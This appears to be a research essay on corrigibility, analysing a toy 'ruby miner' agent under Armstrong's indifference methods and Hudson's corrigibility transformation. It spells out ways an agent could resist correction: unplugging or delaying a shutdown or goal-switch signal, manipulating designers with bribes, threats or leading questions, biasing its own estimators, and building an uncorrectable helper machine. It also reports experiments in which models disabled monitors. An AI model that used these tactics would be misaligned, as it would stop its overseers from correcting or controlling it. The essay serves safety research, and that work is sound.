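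The lower bounds matter because weighted sums alone can miss some efficient actions. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls a result supported if it is best for some set of positive weights, and unsupported if it is efficient but no such weights make it best. In Elahi and colleagues' example with two coins, leaving the system alone gives an unsupported result. For any weights, one of the two ways of forcing X scores higher than leaving the system alone, but neither is a Pareto improvement. B would therefore have to copy that baseline unless it could choose randomly between the two, which could improve on it.

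Lotteries can give B room to improve on an unsupported baseline, but they don't help when A maximises a weighted sum with positive weights, because a lottery's weighted sum is an average of the sums for its actions. Lotteries also make the set of achievable results convex. *Novel insights* has a converse theorem for that case: every weakly efficient result maximises the weighted sum for some weights, though one of them may be zero. With lotteries over a finite list of actions, B has room to improve on A if and only if no pair of positive weights makes A's behaviour the best available.

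### Continuous payoffs and continuous actions

The commenter's argument about ties assumes continuous payoffs, but it also requires the tie probabilities for all pairs of actions to add up to zero. They do if B has finitely many actions, or infinitely many that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The argument can fail when B chooses from a continuous range, such as every possible length of time to spend digging. Each pair of times may tie with probability zero, but there are too many pairs to add up their probabilities in this way.

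Suppose the miner can dig for any time up to eight hours, u measures the total weight of its rubies, and the bag fills up at a time drawn from a continuous distribution. The payoffs can then take any real value in some range. But if the bag is full after six hours, every digging time from six to eight hours yields the same weight of rubies. A may well keep digging for those last two hours, and B can look for sapphires instead without reducing u.

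Uniqueness can extend to continuous ranges under suitable conditions. *Almost Sure Uniqueness of a Global Minimum Without Convexity* (2018) proves that certain random functions have a single lowest point with probability one, even if they have many dips. The same argument works for highest points. Any two points that tie for lowest lie in two separate regions from a numbered list, and those regions must have the same lowest value, so it is enough to show that each such pair of regions ties with probability zero. The miner with a full bag fails this condition, because any two periods after the bag is full have the same best value.

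Even when A's action is the only best one, a continuous range of actions makes the exact floor look expensive. Suppose the miner can spend any amount of time x at the sapphire seam, with

E(u) = 10 − x² and E(w) = 2 + 50x

A chooses x = 0. At x = 0.1, B would lose 0.01 on u and gain 5 on w, a gain 500 times the loss. At x = 0.01, it would lose 0.0001 and gain 0.5, a gain 5,000 times the loss. The ratio of gain to loss is 50/x, which grows without limit as the stop gets shorter, yet the constraint on u rules out every stop.

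Digging straight through is efficient here, but it fails a stricter condition in Ehrgott's slides called proper efficiency. An efficient solution is properly efficient only if there is a fixed number M such that any gain on one objective comes with a loss on another of at least 1/M times its size. The same failure tends to happen wherever A's choice is at a smooth peak of u, because a small step away lowers u in proportion to the square of the step, while w usually changes in proportion to the step itself. A designer who allows a tiny shortfall in u could therefore get a comparatively large gain in w.

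### Where exact ties come from

The argument that ties have probability zero relies on the utility function u being drawn at random. But designers choose u for a purpose, which usually concerns only part of the world. For example, a utility function that counts rubies gives the same value to any two outcomes that differ only in sapphires. In terms of the lemma about reward lists, the designers have chosen an r that lies on many of the hyperplanes that a random draw would miss.

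Exact ties are therefore common in theory. Armstrong's Lemma 4.3 is about such ties. He proved there that the indifferent agent has no preference among actions that affect only its future goal. Among actions that don't affect u, the w-maximising B would pick the best one for w. This improves on A even if A has no false beliefs.

But few actions in the physical world leave u exactly unchanged. Picking up a sapphire takes time, energy and room in the bag. If the miner finds a ruby every six minutes on average and takes five seconds to pick up a sapphire, it loses 5/360 of a ruby in expectation. Since rubies come whole, the delay will make no difference on most nights and lose the miner a ruby on about one night in 72, but that is enough to put expected u below the floor. B can't count on a side effect that raises u either, because if stopping for sapphires turned up extra rubies, A would already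 be doing it.

Ties are most likely when the miner is idle. If it reaches the bank before the doors open, it can look for sapphires nearby without delaying anything. Even then, it might drain its battery or break down before making the deposit. Oddly, giving B a more accurate model of the world can therefore stop it from picking up sapphires. With a crude model that leaves out battery wear, B will find many ties and pick up many sapphires, but with a better one it may find that collecting each sapphire lowers the expected number of rubies by a millionth.

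Designers can also create a tie on purpose. The blog post *defining corrigible and useful goals*, which sets out the corrigibility transformation, describes an agent that can reject updates to its goal without penalty. Each action is rewarded with the value it would have had if the agent had rejected updates, whether or not the agent actually does so. Accepting and rejecting therefore have equal value, and a small bonus for accepting makes the agent prefer it. The tie follows from how the designers define the reward, so it doesn't depend on two plans happening to yield the same number of rubies.

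A similar bonus for raising w would settle ties for the u-maximising B. It would not get B to make a stop that loses a hundredth of a ruby if the designers had included both baseline constraints. If they had included only the constraint on w, the bonus would lead B to make that stop and fall below the floor on rubies. For example, with a bonus of 0.001 for each unit of w, the brief stop would be worth 10.04 to B and digging straight through only 10.002.

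## How can the baseline leave room for improvement?

The copying result assumes that A has already chosen the best action for u. Armstrong answered that A can miss a better action because it ignores the switch. B takes the switch into account, so it can gain some u and then give up part of that gain to raise w. B's slack is the amount by which it could beat A's expected u. With no slack, B has to copy A or look for another action with exactly the same expected u.

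### Why the proof doesn't apply

Let q be the probability of the switch, and assume that B can't influence it. An action's expected u is then an average over two cases:

E(u|a) = (1 − q) · E(u|a, no switch) + q · E(u|a, switch)

The constraint on u compares these averages, but A considers only one of the two cases. In the 2015 paper, Armstrong's indifferent agent chooses the action with the highest E(u|a, u→u), the expected u if the signal to switch fails. A's action is therefore the best one for a night without a switch, but the copying proof requires it to have the highest average.

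B beats A on u if it can find an action b for which

q · (b's lead over A's action if the switch happens) > (1 − q) · (A's lead over b if it doesn't)

If the switch is unlikely, or if A's action does almost as well as any other when the switch happens, there may be no such action, in which case the commenter is right.

The argument doesn't depend on building A by utility indifference. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes another method, ignorance, in which designers build an agent to behave as if it were certain not to be shut down or have its software changed. It credits Armstrong with showing that ignorance and indifference are equivalent in a certain sense. An agent built by either method could serve as A and would make the same mistake about the deadline.

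### One night's mining

Armstrong's reply describes a miner rushing to the bank but gives no figures, so the figures here are invented. The miner digs up one stone an hour, choosing a ruby or a sapphire each time, and its bag holds 12 stones. The bank is an hour's walk away, midnight is 10 hours off, and the miner can make only one trip to the bank. With probability 0.9, its designers switch it to sapphires at midnight, and it then abandons any rubies it hasn't banked.

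A digs for 12 hours to fill its bag with rubies and would reach the bank three hours after midnight. It deposits them only if the switch hasn't happened, so E(u|A) = 0.1 × 12 = 1.2.

Suppose B's only alternative to this plan is an early trip. It digs for nine hours, walks for one, and reaches the bank just in time with r rubies and s = 9 − r sapphires. The rubies count towards u whether or not the switch follows. The sapphires matter only if it does. Leaving aside any sapphires dug after midnight,

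E(u|B) = r and E(w|B) = 0.9s = 0.9(9 − r)

A has no sapphires at midnight, so E(w|A) = 0. B therefore meets both constraints with any r from 1.2 to 9, and its slack is 9 − 1.2 = 7.8 rubies. The general condition gives the same figure. B leads by nine rubies if the switch happens, which is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and A leads by three if it doesn't, which is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the difference is 8.1 − 0.3 = 7.8.

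| B maximises | As a function of r | Rubies | Sapphires | Expected w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | r | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| w | 0.9(9 − r) | 1.2 | 7.8 | 7.02 |
| Sum | r + 0.9(9 − r) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | r × 0.9(9 − r) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.05 |
| Product of gains over A | (r − 1.2) × 0.9(9 − r) | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.51 |

As in the earlier example with 60 gems, swapping a ruby for a sapphire lowers the sum, this time by 0.1, and the product of gains is highest halfway between the floor and the maximum.

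The fractions are averages. B can average 1.2 rubies by digging one with probability 0.8 and two with probability 0.2. If it couldn't randomize, it would have to dig two.

Only the two product rules put B ahead of A on both objectives.

### How likely must the switch be?

For any probability q, A's expected total is 12(1 − q) rubies, and the early trip banks at most nine. The early trip is better for u only if

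9 > 12(1 − q), which means q > 0.25

Below 0.25, A's plan is better for rubies despite its false assumption, because a full bag is worth the small risk of missing the deadline. B then copies A in every version. At exactly 0.25 the two plans tie, so B could go early with nine rubies but couldn't swap even one for a sapphire.

| Probability of the switch | A's expected rubies | B's slack | Rubies B banks under the product of gains |
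|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.8 | None | B copies A |
| 0.3 | 8.4 | 0.6 | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.12 | 8.88 | 4.56 |

The threshold also depends on the time left. If midnight is T hours away, with T < 13, an early trip banks up to T − 1 stones, so it helps only if T − 1 exceeds 12(1 − q). With two hours left, B could bank one ruby, which is less than the 1.2 that A expects, so B copies A even though the switch is 90% likely. With 12 hours left, B could bank 11, which gives it a slack of 9.8. With 13 hours left, the slack disappears because A can fill its bag and still reach the bank on time.

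Beating A on u may not be enough either, because the early trip can lower w. So far the example has ignored sapphires dug after midnight. A is still at the mine at midnight, so if the switch happens, it can start digging sapphires at once. B is at the bank and must walk an hour back, so it digs one fewer sapphire. To meet the floor on w, B must bring at least one sapphire on the early trip, which leaves room for at most eight rubies.

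The early trip then meets both constraints only if 8 is at least 12(1 − q), so the threshold for q rises from a quarter to a third. Between those two probabilities, B could bank more rubies than A expects to, but only by doing worse on its future goal, so it copies A. Armstrong's step from a gain on u to a gain on w therefore needs a qualification, because the slack must first make up for whatever the new plan loses on w.

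### Whose beliefs set the floor?

As in the earlier example, the floor depends on B's estimate of the switch. Under A's own assumption, the floor would be 12 rubies. The early trip yields at most nine, and by B's estimate A's plan yields 12(1 − q), so B would have no permitted plan if there were even a one-in-a-million chance of a switch.

Judging B's plans by A's assumption as well would make A's plan feasible again, but no other plan, because only a full bag yields 12 rubies. The constraint on w would also become meaningless, because a switch with zero probability gives every future goal zero weight.

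Consistency matters for other indifference methods too. Armstrong and O'Rourke write that if an agent's model differs from the truth, designers should apply these methods within the agent's model. But if that model is wrong, the floor can still be too low. Suppose B puts the probability of the switch at 0.9 when it is really 0.1. B sets the floor at 1.2 rubies, although A would average 10.8. The u-maximising B banks nine and falls 1.8 short of A, while the w-maximising B banks 1.2 and falls 9.6 short.

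The opposite error is less harmful. A miner that puts the probability at 0.1 when it is 0.9 copies A, so it misses an improvement but does no worse than the baseline. Designers who care most about not falling below the baseline would therefore want any error in B's estimate of the switch to be on the low side.

A itself doesn't have to hold a false belief, which makes the floor easier to calculate. Armstrong's March 2015 blog post *Utility vs Probability* shows how to imitate a change of belief by changing the utility function. If the agent can't influence some event X, doubling its utility in every world where X happens affects its choices exactly as doubling the odds of X would. Setting its utility to zero in those worlds makes it act as if X were impossible.

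To turn the miner into A this way, the designers multiply u by zero in every world where the switch happens. The full bag then scores 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 and the early trip scores 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so A keeps digging even though it puts the probability of the switch at 0.9. That probability estimate also gives the correct floor. An agent that believed the switch was impossible would put its expected total at 12, and the designers would need a second, accurate model to correct that figure.

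A commenter on that post asked Armstrong for a case where changing the utility and changing the beliefs would lead to different results. Armstrong admitted that he really preferred the first because every proposal he had heard for giving an AI system false beliefs seemed to fail, so changing the utility felt safer. He then suggested that changing one probability might make it inconsistent with others. The commenter replied that designers can avoid this by raising the probability of every world where X is true by the same factor, which is again equivalent to changing the utility. The commenter seems to be right about A's actions, but the baseline constraints also use the agent's estimates, and there the two methods differ.

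The distortion has to be large to create any slack. By the miner's true estimate, the odds against a switch are 1 to 9, and the full bag is the better plan only if they exceed 3 to 1. So designers would have to multiply the odds by more than 27 to make A choose the full bag. If they only doubled the odds, A would go to the bank early with nine rubies and B would have no slack.

### A poor baseline gives little protection

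In this example, the floor and the slack always add up to nine rubies when the early trip is worthwhile, so any extra slack for B lowers the floor protecting the current goal by the same amount. At a switch probability of 0.99, the floor is 0.12 rubies. The w-maximising B could meet it by banking about one ruby every eight nights and otherwise digging only sapphires. If A never reached the bank, the floor would be zero and the constraint on u would permit any plan.

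This is a serious weakness if the designers want B to keep working for its current goal until they change it. The floor of 1.2 depends on the size of the bag, the distance to the bank and the time of the switch, not on how many rubies the designers can spare. If they need five, they could set the floor at five without using A.

But a number chosen in advance may be impossible to reach. If the designers had demanded ten rubies, B would have had no permitted plan, whereas B can meet a floor based on A as long as it can do what A does. The designers can also set such a floor without knowing what the mine will yield. This seems most useful when A is the agent they would otherwise deploy, because they then know that B doesn't expect to do worse than A.

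Some methods can use a poor reference policy without this drawback. In one version of their concert example, Armstrong and O'Rourke use a default policy of always asking for identification, which has an expected reward of −1. The default only determines who should get a drink, which is anyone who would have a wristband if the robot always checked. The robot then serves visitors according to its best estimate of their age. The default's low reward doesn't matter here because the robot doesn't measure its own performance against it.

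### Other sources of slack

B can also have slack when A makes no mistake about the switch. Suppose A allows for midnight and plans an early trip. If B has the same abilities, information and options, the floor is nine rubies and B can only copy A. An advantage in any of them can give B some slack:

- **Skill.** If A digs only two stones every three hours, it will have six when it has to leave. B digs nine, so its slack is three.
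- **Information.** If A thinks the bank is three hours away, it leaves after seven hours and banks seven rubies. B knows the real distance and can bank nine, which gives it a slack of two.
- **Options.** If B can use a deposit box at the mine and A can't, B can dig for all ten hours and bank ten rubies, one more than A.

B may also learn something before it has to commit. Suppose that an hour before midnight, B alone learns from a posted notice whether the switch will happen. B leaves with nine rubies if the switch is coming and stays to fill its bag if not, for an expected total of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 12 = 9.3. Its slack is 0.3, although it had the same beliefs as A at the start of the night.

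B's advantage over A has to help with u. If B could dig two sapphires an hour while A could dig only one, each sapphire would still take the time B needs to dig half a ruby. With the floor at nine, B couldn't dig any sapphires.

Differences like these arise whenever designers replace an old system with a more capable one, so they don't have to build a fault into A on purpose. But B has to predict how the old system would have behaved, including its mistakes.

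### Mutual gains from different beliefs

Different beliefs can produce mutual gains in another way when a machine serves several people. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considered two people who build a machine to act for both of them, although they disagree about the facts and the goals. Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), illustrate the result with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, while Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

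Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this policy, which is in effect a bet between them, to an equal split.

The general theorem covers a machine that makes a series of decisions. To be Pareto optimal, the machine must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs. It must also multiply the weight on each person's utility by the probability that person assigned to the machine's observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. If they had held the same beliefs, the weights would have stayed fixed, and the machine would have maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

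Desai and colleagues tested this on a simulated frozen lake where two people wanted a robot to reach different goals. The first believed that every move would succeed, and the second believed that one in five would fail. The robot set off towards the second person's goal, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned towards the first person's. Eight successes had a probability of 1 under the first person's beliefs and 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, under the second's, so the relative weight on the first person's goal had grown about sixfold. The second person's estimate of the future reward then fell sharply.

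The researchers note that a losing party may be tempted to stop cooperating at such a moment. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), an earlier paper on the same theorem, suggests that people could negotiate better contracts by making these implicit bets explicit, if they remain willing to uphold the contracts after the bets are settled.

It is debatable whether such gains are real improvements. If the probability of red is p, Alice's expected share is worth 30p and Bob's is worth 30(1 − p). For both to do better than under an equal split, p would have to be both above two thirds and below one third. So nobody with a single consistent estimate of p could think that the policy benefits both.

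In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that when people agree on a choice for different reasons, their agreement does not oblige anyone else to endorse it. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which supporters and opponents of an amendment all vote for a two-thirds rule, because each group believes that more than two thirds of the voters agree with it. The two groups can't both be right, so the paper evaluates voting rules using a common set of beliefs.

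Armstrong's design avoids the objection because B judges both u and w by its own beliefs, not A's false assumption. People who disagree with B about the switch may still accept its plan as an improvement. In the simplified example without the walk back, 5.1 rubies and 3.9 sapphires beat A's plan on both objectives for anyone who puts the probability of the switch above 0.575. But the w-maximising plan's 1.2 rubies fall below the floor for anyone who puts the probability below 0.9.

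## Does the constrained agent still accept correction?

B banks more rubies than A because it plans for the switch, but an agent that plans for the switch can also work out what it would gain by stopping it. A has no motive to stop the switch, because its compensating terms give it the same expected score whether or not the switch happens. B has no compensating terms, so it compares real expectations, and the switch usually lowers expected u and raises expected w.

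Armstrong presents B as an improvement on a corrigible agent, but *predicted corrigibility pareto improvements* doesn't prove that B inherits A's indifference. The calculations for B below apply Armstrong's constraints to the ruby miner, with some invented additions, and are not published results.

### Blocking the switch

Suppose the switch arrives as a radio signal at midnight, and the miner can unplug its receiver without losing anything. If the signal gets through, the designers also fit a new battery, which the switched miner uses to dig K sapphires. Otherwise the miner stops after its one trip to the bank. As before, the bag holds 12 stones, an early trip delivers at most nine, and the switch happens with probability 0.9 if nobody interferes. Let v count every sapphire the miner digs, whatever it values at the time.

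A expects 1.2 rubies and 0.9K sapphires. B can bank nine rubies if it leaves the receiver alone. Unplugging the receiver lets it fill the bag and bank up to 12, so the u-maximising B will block the switch unless the constraint on w prevents it.

Whether the constrained agent still accepts correction depends on the weights p_i, which Armstrong defines as the agent's estimates of the probability that it will change to v_i at midnight. Once B can affect that change, the designers have to decide whether to keep the estimates fixed or let B revise them for each plan.

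With the weight frozen at 0.9,

E(w|A) = 0.9 × 0.9K and E(w|B) = 0.9s

where s is the number of sapphires B digs after unplugging the receiver. (The 0.9 appears twice for A because it is both the weight on v and the probability that anyone digs the K sapphires.) B can therefore block the switch only if it digs at least 0.9K sapphires itself. That leaves room for 12 − 0.9K rubies, which is more than nine only when K is below about 3.3. For K = 2, B unplugs the receiver and returns with 10.2 rubies and 1.8 sapphires on average. For K = 20 it would need 18 sapphires, which don't fit in the bag.

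If B recomputes the weight after blocking, the probability of a switch is zero and so is w. The constraint becomes 0 ≥ 0, which every plan satisfies, so B blocks the switch however large K is. The designers could instead weight each agent's results by the probability of a switch under that agent's own plan. A's side would then stay at 0.81K while B's side fell to zero, so B could never block the switch completely, no matter how many sapphires it dug.

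| Weight on v | Condition for blocking | u-maximising B when K = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at 0.9 | s ≥ 0.9K | Accepts the switch, banks 9 rubies |
| Recomputed for both agents | 0 ≥ 0 | Blocks the switch, banks 12 rubies |
| Each agent's own probability | 0 ≥ 0.81K | Accepts the switch, banks 9 rubies |

Frozen weights look like a reasonable safeguard in this table only because B can't do the later work itself. Suppose B has a spare battery that lets it dig another 20 stones. If it accepts the switch, it expects 18 sapphires from its later self and 11 rubies, nine from the early trip and two from the 0.1 chance that it stays a ruby miner. If it blocks the switch, it can dig 32 stones, 18 of them sapphires and 14 rubies. Blocking leaves expected w the same and raises expected u by three rubies, but the designers lose control of the miner and can no longer correct it if it has misjudged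 what they want next. The constraint protects the expected number of sapphires, and a capable enough agent can supply those without letting anyone change its goal.

If B can delay the signal until three in the morning, it can bank a full bag and then accept its new goal, without blocking anything. The new battery lasts just as long when it arrives late, so expected sapphires don't change, and the delay meets both constraints under all three weighting rules. Even if the switched miner collected three fewer sapphires because of the delay, B could make up the expected loss with 2.7 sapphires of its own and still bank 9.3 rubies. An agent that delays its designers' correction until it has finished its task isn't tolerating correction in the sense Soares and colleagues had in mind.

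### Causing and steering the switch

The w-maximising B has the opposite motive. With K = 20 and no interference, it digs 7.8 sapphires and the minimum 1.2 rubies, and expects 18 more sapphires after midnight, or 20 if it can make the switch certain. With frozen weights, B would therefore give up to two of tonight's sapphires to guarantee that the signal arrives. With recomputed weights the incentive is stronger, because the weight on every sapphire rises from 0.9 to 1. Expected w rises from 23.2 to 27.8, although B expects only two more stones.

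Helpfully, this B would repair a faulty receiver, whereas an indifferent agent might dismantle it for parts. But it would also alarm the designers into changing its goal if that were the easiest way to ensure the change.

A choice of future goals makes matters worse. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance of a switch to sapphires and a 0.1 chance of a switch to pebbles, and that the switched miner would find 20 sapphires or 1,000 pebbles. Leaving out tonight's stones,

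E(w|A) = 0.8 × (0.8 × 20) + 0.1 × (0.1 × 1,000) = 22.8

If B persuades the designers to choose pebbles, w rises to 100 with frozen weights and 1,000 with recomputed ones. Making sapphires certain would give a w of only 16 or 20, respectively. So B argues for pebbles, the goal its designers were least likely to want. A separate floor for each possible goal would prevent this here, since expected sapphires would drop from 16 to the few that B can dig tonight.

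Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, raise the same concern about agents that can rewrite their own code. Such agents may change their goals to ones that are easier to achieve. B could do the same without access to its code if it had some influence over the people who have access.

The closest published analysis is Armstrong's "Cake or Death" example, in which an agent is undecided between valuing cake and valuing death. Even when it scores its later actions by its later values, it won't ask its programmers which to value if it has already worked out that they will answer "cake". Asking would commit it to baking a single cake, worth 1, while staying undecided lets it cause three deaths, worth 1.5. When cake is the plentiful option, the agent instead schemes to get the answer.

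Armstrong also describes how a capable agent might get the answer it prefers. It could ask when people are tired, use leading questions or deliberately ambiguous language, or bribe or threaten somebody. It might also take over the communication channel and send itself the answer.

He considers a condition to prevent this: no action may change the expected probability that a given goal is the correct one. The agent could still ask questions, as long as it couldn't predict which way the answers would shift that probability. But the condition is too weak. Suppose cake and death are equally likely to be moral, and the agent will be able to make three of one and one of the other. It will learn which is plentiful before it acts, so it expects a value of 1.5 from making three of something with a 0.5 chance of being moral. Then a reliable source tells it that the moral option is the scarce one. Cake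 and death remain equally likely to be moral, so the condition holds, but the agent now expects only 1 and would rather not have been told.

B has the same loophole. Suppose the designers are equally likely to choose sapphires or emeralds. One seam holds 20 stones and the other holds five, and either is equally likely to be the rich one. If the designers' choice is independent of which seam is rich, the switched miner expects 12.5 stones of the kind it values. If B can arrange for the designers to choose whichever stone is plentiful, it expects 20, even though each goal still has a probability of one half. Armstrong's stronger condition would rule this out, because it applies to the probability of each goal given any further fact, including which seam is rich.

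*Learning values versus indifference*, a blog post comparing these two kinds of agent, explains why the good and bad motives tend to come together. When an agent is uncertain which of two goals is correct, its expected utility is a convex function of the probability that one of them is correct, because learning the right goal can't make it worse off on average. This gives the agent an incentive to protect the process by which it learns. But one end of the curve is usually higher than the other, so the agent also has an incentive to move towards that end. For an indifferent agent, compensation makes the curve flat, which removes both motives. The post suggests using compensation only to make the two ends level, but reports that this idea has many problems and doesn't yet work.

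A commenter argued that the manipulation comes from treating people's answers as the truth about value instead of as evidence for it. An agent that treats human morality as only one possible cause of a button press gains nothing by pressing the button itself. The commenter admitted that nobody knows how to write down the model such an agent would need. Such a model would not fix the problem in B, because B's weights are probabilities that it will be switched, not probabilities that a goal is right, and they count switches obtained by trickery.

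### Lowering the estimate of A's results

B can also loosen the constraints without touching the switch. The floors are B's own estimates of what A would achieve, so B would have more freedom if those estimates were lower.

Suppose B came to believe, wrongly, that A's bag has a hole and would lose half its stones on the way to the bank. The floor on rubies would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and the w-maximising B could dig another 0.6 sapphires. The u-maximising B would benefit from underestimating K. If it believed that its later self would find two sapphires instead of 20, it could unplug its receiver even with frozen weights. B never carries out A's plan, so it may never see evidence of the error.

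B can't gain this advantage through ordinary investigation. Armstrong gives the standard proof that an agent that updates by Bayes's rule can't expect new evidence to move a probability in a particular direction. If B honestly checks whether the bag has a hole, the floor may go up or down, but on average it stays the same. To lower it predictably, B has to change how it makes its estimates.

Whether the constraints permit tampering depends on when B applies them. If B commits to a complete policy at the start and judges it by its beliefs at that time, tampering and then banking 0.6 rubies falls short of 1.2. If B reapplies the constraints at every step, using the estimator it has by then, each step can pass even though the whole sequence would have failed if judged at the start.

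*Double Corrigibility* raises a similar problem for the indifferent agent. The compensation it receives at a switch is E(u|u→u) − E(v|u→v), and the agent calculates both terms. If it knows a switch is coming, it can gain by replacing its estimator E with another, E′, that is optimistic about u and pessimistic about v. Armstrong notes that the agent won't wreck its estimator completely, because it will have to rely on E′ afterwards, but it "certainly can twist it a bit". The agent gains from this only if a switch follows, so it is no longer indifferent to the switch.

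B has less reason than that to avoid distorting its estimates of A, because it relies on its estimates of its own plans and can leave those undistorted.

Armstrong's proposed repair is a second layer of compensation. Let ρ be the present estimator, ρ′ the one that would replace it, and C the total of all the compensation the agent will ever receive. An action that changes ρ to ρ′ earns the agent

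E_ρ(C|ρ→ρ) − E_ρ(C|ρ→ρ′)

This is the compensation the agent would have expected without the change, minus the compensation it expects with the change, both calculated by the old estimator. If tampering would bring in 5 extra units of compensation, the agent loses 5 units. It can still improve its estimator for other reasons.

Something similar should work for B's floors. When B changes its estimator, the designers could add the drop that the old estimator predicted back to the new floor. In the bag example, the floor would then be 0.6 + (1.2 − 0.6) = 1.2. Armstrong's caveats apply here too. The method removes only the advantages that the agent can foresee with its present estimator, and that estimator has to make sensible predictions about itself and its replacement.

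### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson, began as a 2025 preprint and appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Its method rewards each action as if the agent had rejected updates and adds a small bonus for accepting them. The reward for taking action a in situation s is Q(s, a, reject), plus δ if the agent accepts updates, where Q is the action's long-run value under the original goal.

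The designers make the agent myopic, so that it optimizes only the reward for its current action. Myopia alone wouldn't be enough, because the long-run value is higher if the goal survives. But an agent that can reject any update without penalty has no reason to give up anything to prevent one. It also has no reason to provoke an update, because it gets the bonus whether or not one arrives. The designers also issue the reward before the agent carries out the action, so the agent can't increase the reward by tampering with its own goal.

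Hudson tested this in a gridworld, a simulated map of square tiles. To reach its target, the agent had to cross two tiles that each had a 90% chance of sending a shutdown signal. Only one tile sent its signal through a channel the designers had set aside for corrections. The agent could disable either tile by pressing a button, and Hudson wanted it to disable only the tile that wasn't authorized to shut it down. The table gives results from 64 training runs for each design, with both tiles active at the start.

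| Design | Accepted shutdown | Reached the target | Disabled the designated signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 11% | 3% |
| Standard training | 6% | 88% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutdown | 9% | 86% | 11% |
| Agent unable to refuse | 0% | 48% | 63% |

The signal came only 90% of the time, so the first figure could hardly be higher than 89%. The last row is the most instructive for B. Hudson took away the agent's ability to refuse shutdown, and the agent learned to press the button that stopped the request from being sent. When the designated tile was off from the beginning, the transformed agent reached the target in every run, so its willingness to shut down did not reduce its performance there.

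Hudson also tried the method on three language models. They had to pass coding tests that were impossible to pass honestly, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the prompt described the transformed goal. This is weaker evidence than the gridworld results because the prompt included an instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". The models may have done little more than follow that instruction.

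The transformed agent ignores upcoming updates, much as A does. In the ruby miner example, the method scores each plan as if the miner would reject the switch. A full bag scores 12 + δ and an early trip scores 9 + δ, so the miner digs past midnight, accepts its new goal and abandons the rubies. It averages 1.2, the same as A. This is consistent with Hudson's theorem that the transformation does not reduce performance, because the theorem covers performance only until someone requests an update.

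Hudson's second experiment shows the same behaviour. An agent collected fruit, and picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make it avoid unripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agent accepted an update about 98% of the time, compared with 5% after standard training. The transformed agent ignored the supervision, and its goal changed after about two steps. By then it had picked 0.9 ripe fruit on average, while the standard agent picked eight. Like the miner with a full bag, the transformed agent didn't hurry, though it could have gathered the safe fruit before its goal changed.

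Hudson's definition of corrigibility requires this. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, a goal is corrigible if guaranteeing that it survives designated updates would never change which actions are best. A passes, since it fills its bag either way. B fails even if it never touches the receiver, because it would stop hurrying to the bank if it knew its goal would survive. So the improvement Armstrong wanted counts as a failure of corrigibility by this standard. Hudson acknowledges that the definition is fairly strict and that a weaker one may be enough for some purposes.

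The agent may also prevent correction when it loses nothing by doing so. The ruby miner loses nothing by unplugging the receiver, so the transformed miner scores 12 + δ whether or not it unplugs it. Hudson recommends ensuring that an agent loses at least a little by disrupting the update channel.

### Planning for the switch without influencing it

B needs to expect the switch without wanting to change its probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke list removing the agent's motive to manipulate an event as one aim of indifference methods, and making the agent behave as if the event could never happen as another. A meets both aims, but B would ideally meet only the first.

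One way to try this, derived from their distinction, is to score all of B's plans with the probability of a midnight switch held at 0.9, whatever the plan would do to the receiver:

0.9 × E(u|plan, switch at midnight) + 0.1 × E(u|plan, no switch)

The early trip still scores 9. Unplugging the receiver and filling the bag scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, because B must count the case where the signal comes anyway. Stalling also scores 1.2. If B uses the same fixed probabilities for w, it gains nothing by causing the switch or by steering the designers towards pebbles. B therefore makes the early trip to the bank and does not otherwise interfere with its designers.

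This has two drawbacks. B has to estimate what would happen if a signal arrived through an unplugged receiver, which is an odd thing to have beliefs about. B also loses the w-maximiser's motive to keep the receiver working.

B can still get around the switch without influencing it. Suppose B spends an hour building a small machine that takes over the bag at midnight, digs the last three rubies and carries all 12 to the bank. The machine doesn't disturb the switched miner, so w stays at its floor, and B scores 12 instead of 9. A wouldn't build the machine, because A plans to do the work itself. The designers can change the miner's goal as easily as before, but they can't correct the machine.

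Soares and colleagues anticipated this when they required corrigible systems to preserve people's ability to correct any new systems they build. Hudson's extended version of the transformation gives the agent a veto over updates to the agents it creates, and values its actions as if it used that veto. The transformation also penalizes the agent for creating any agent that isn't corrigible in the same way, by more than it could gain from doing so. For this to work, the designers need to know which actions create such agents. Hudson leaves a full definition to later work and suggests that, for now, the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal, which would exclude building a simple ruby-digging machine.

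## What changes when the agent acts repeatedly and must estimate the values?

So far the ruby miner has chosen one plan for one night and has known every relevant probability. An agent used for longer makes many choices in a row and has to learn from experience what each one leads to. Designers can then apply the baseline constraints to the whole run or to every step, and the two versions permit different behaviour. When B has to estimate the values, it may copy a mediocre baseline because it can't tell whether anything else is safe.

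### A constraint on every step

The usual model of repeated choice is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Every step brings a reward. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The value of a policy in a given state is the expected discounted total of its rewards from there on. With two objectives, each step brings two rewards, one that adds up to u and one that adds up to w, so each policy has two values.

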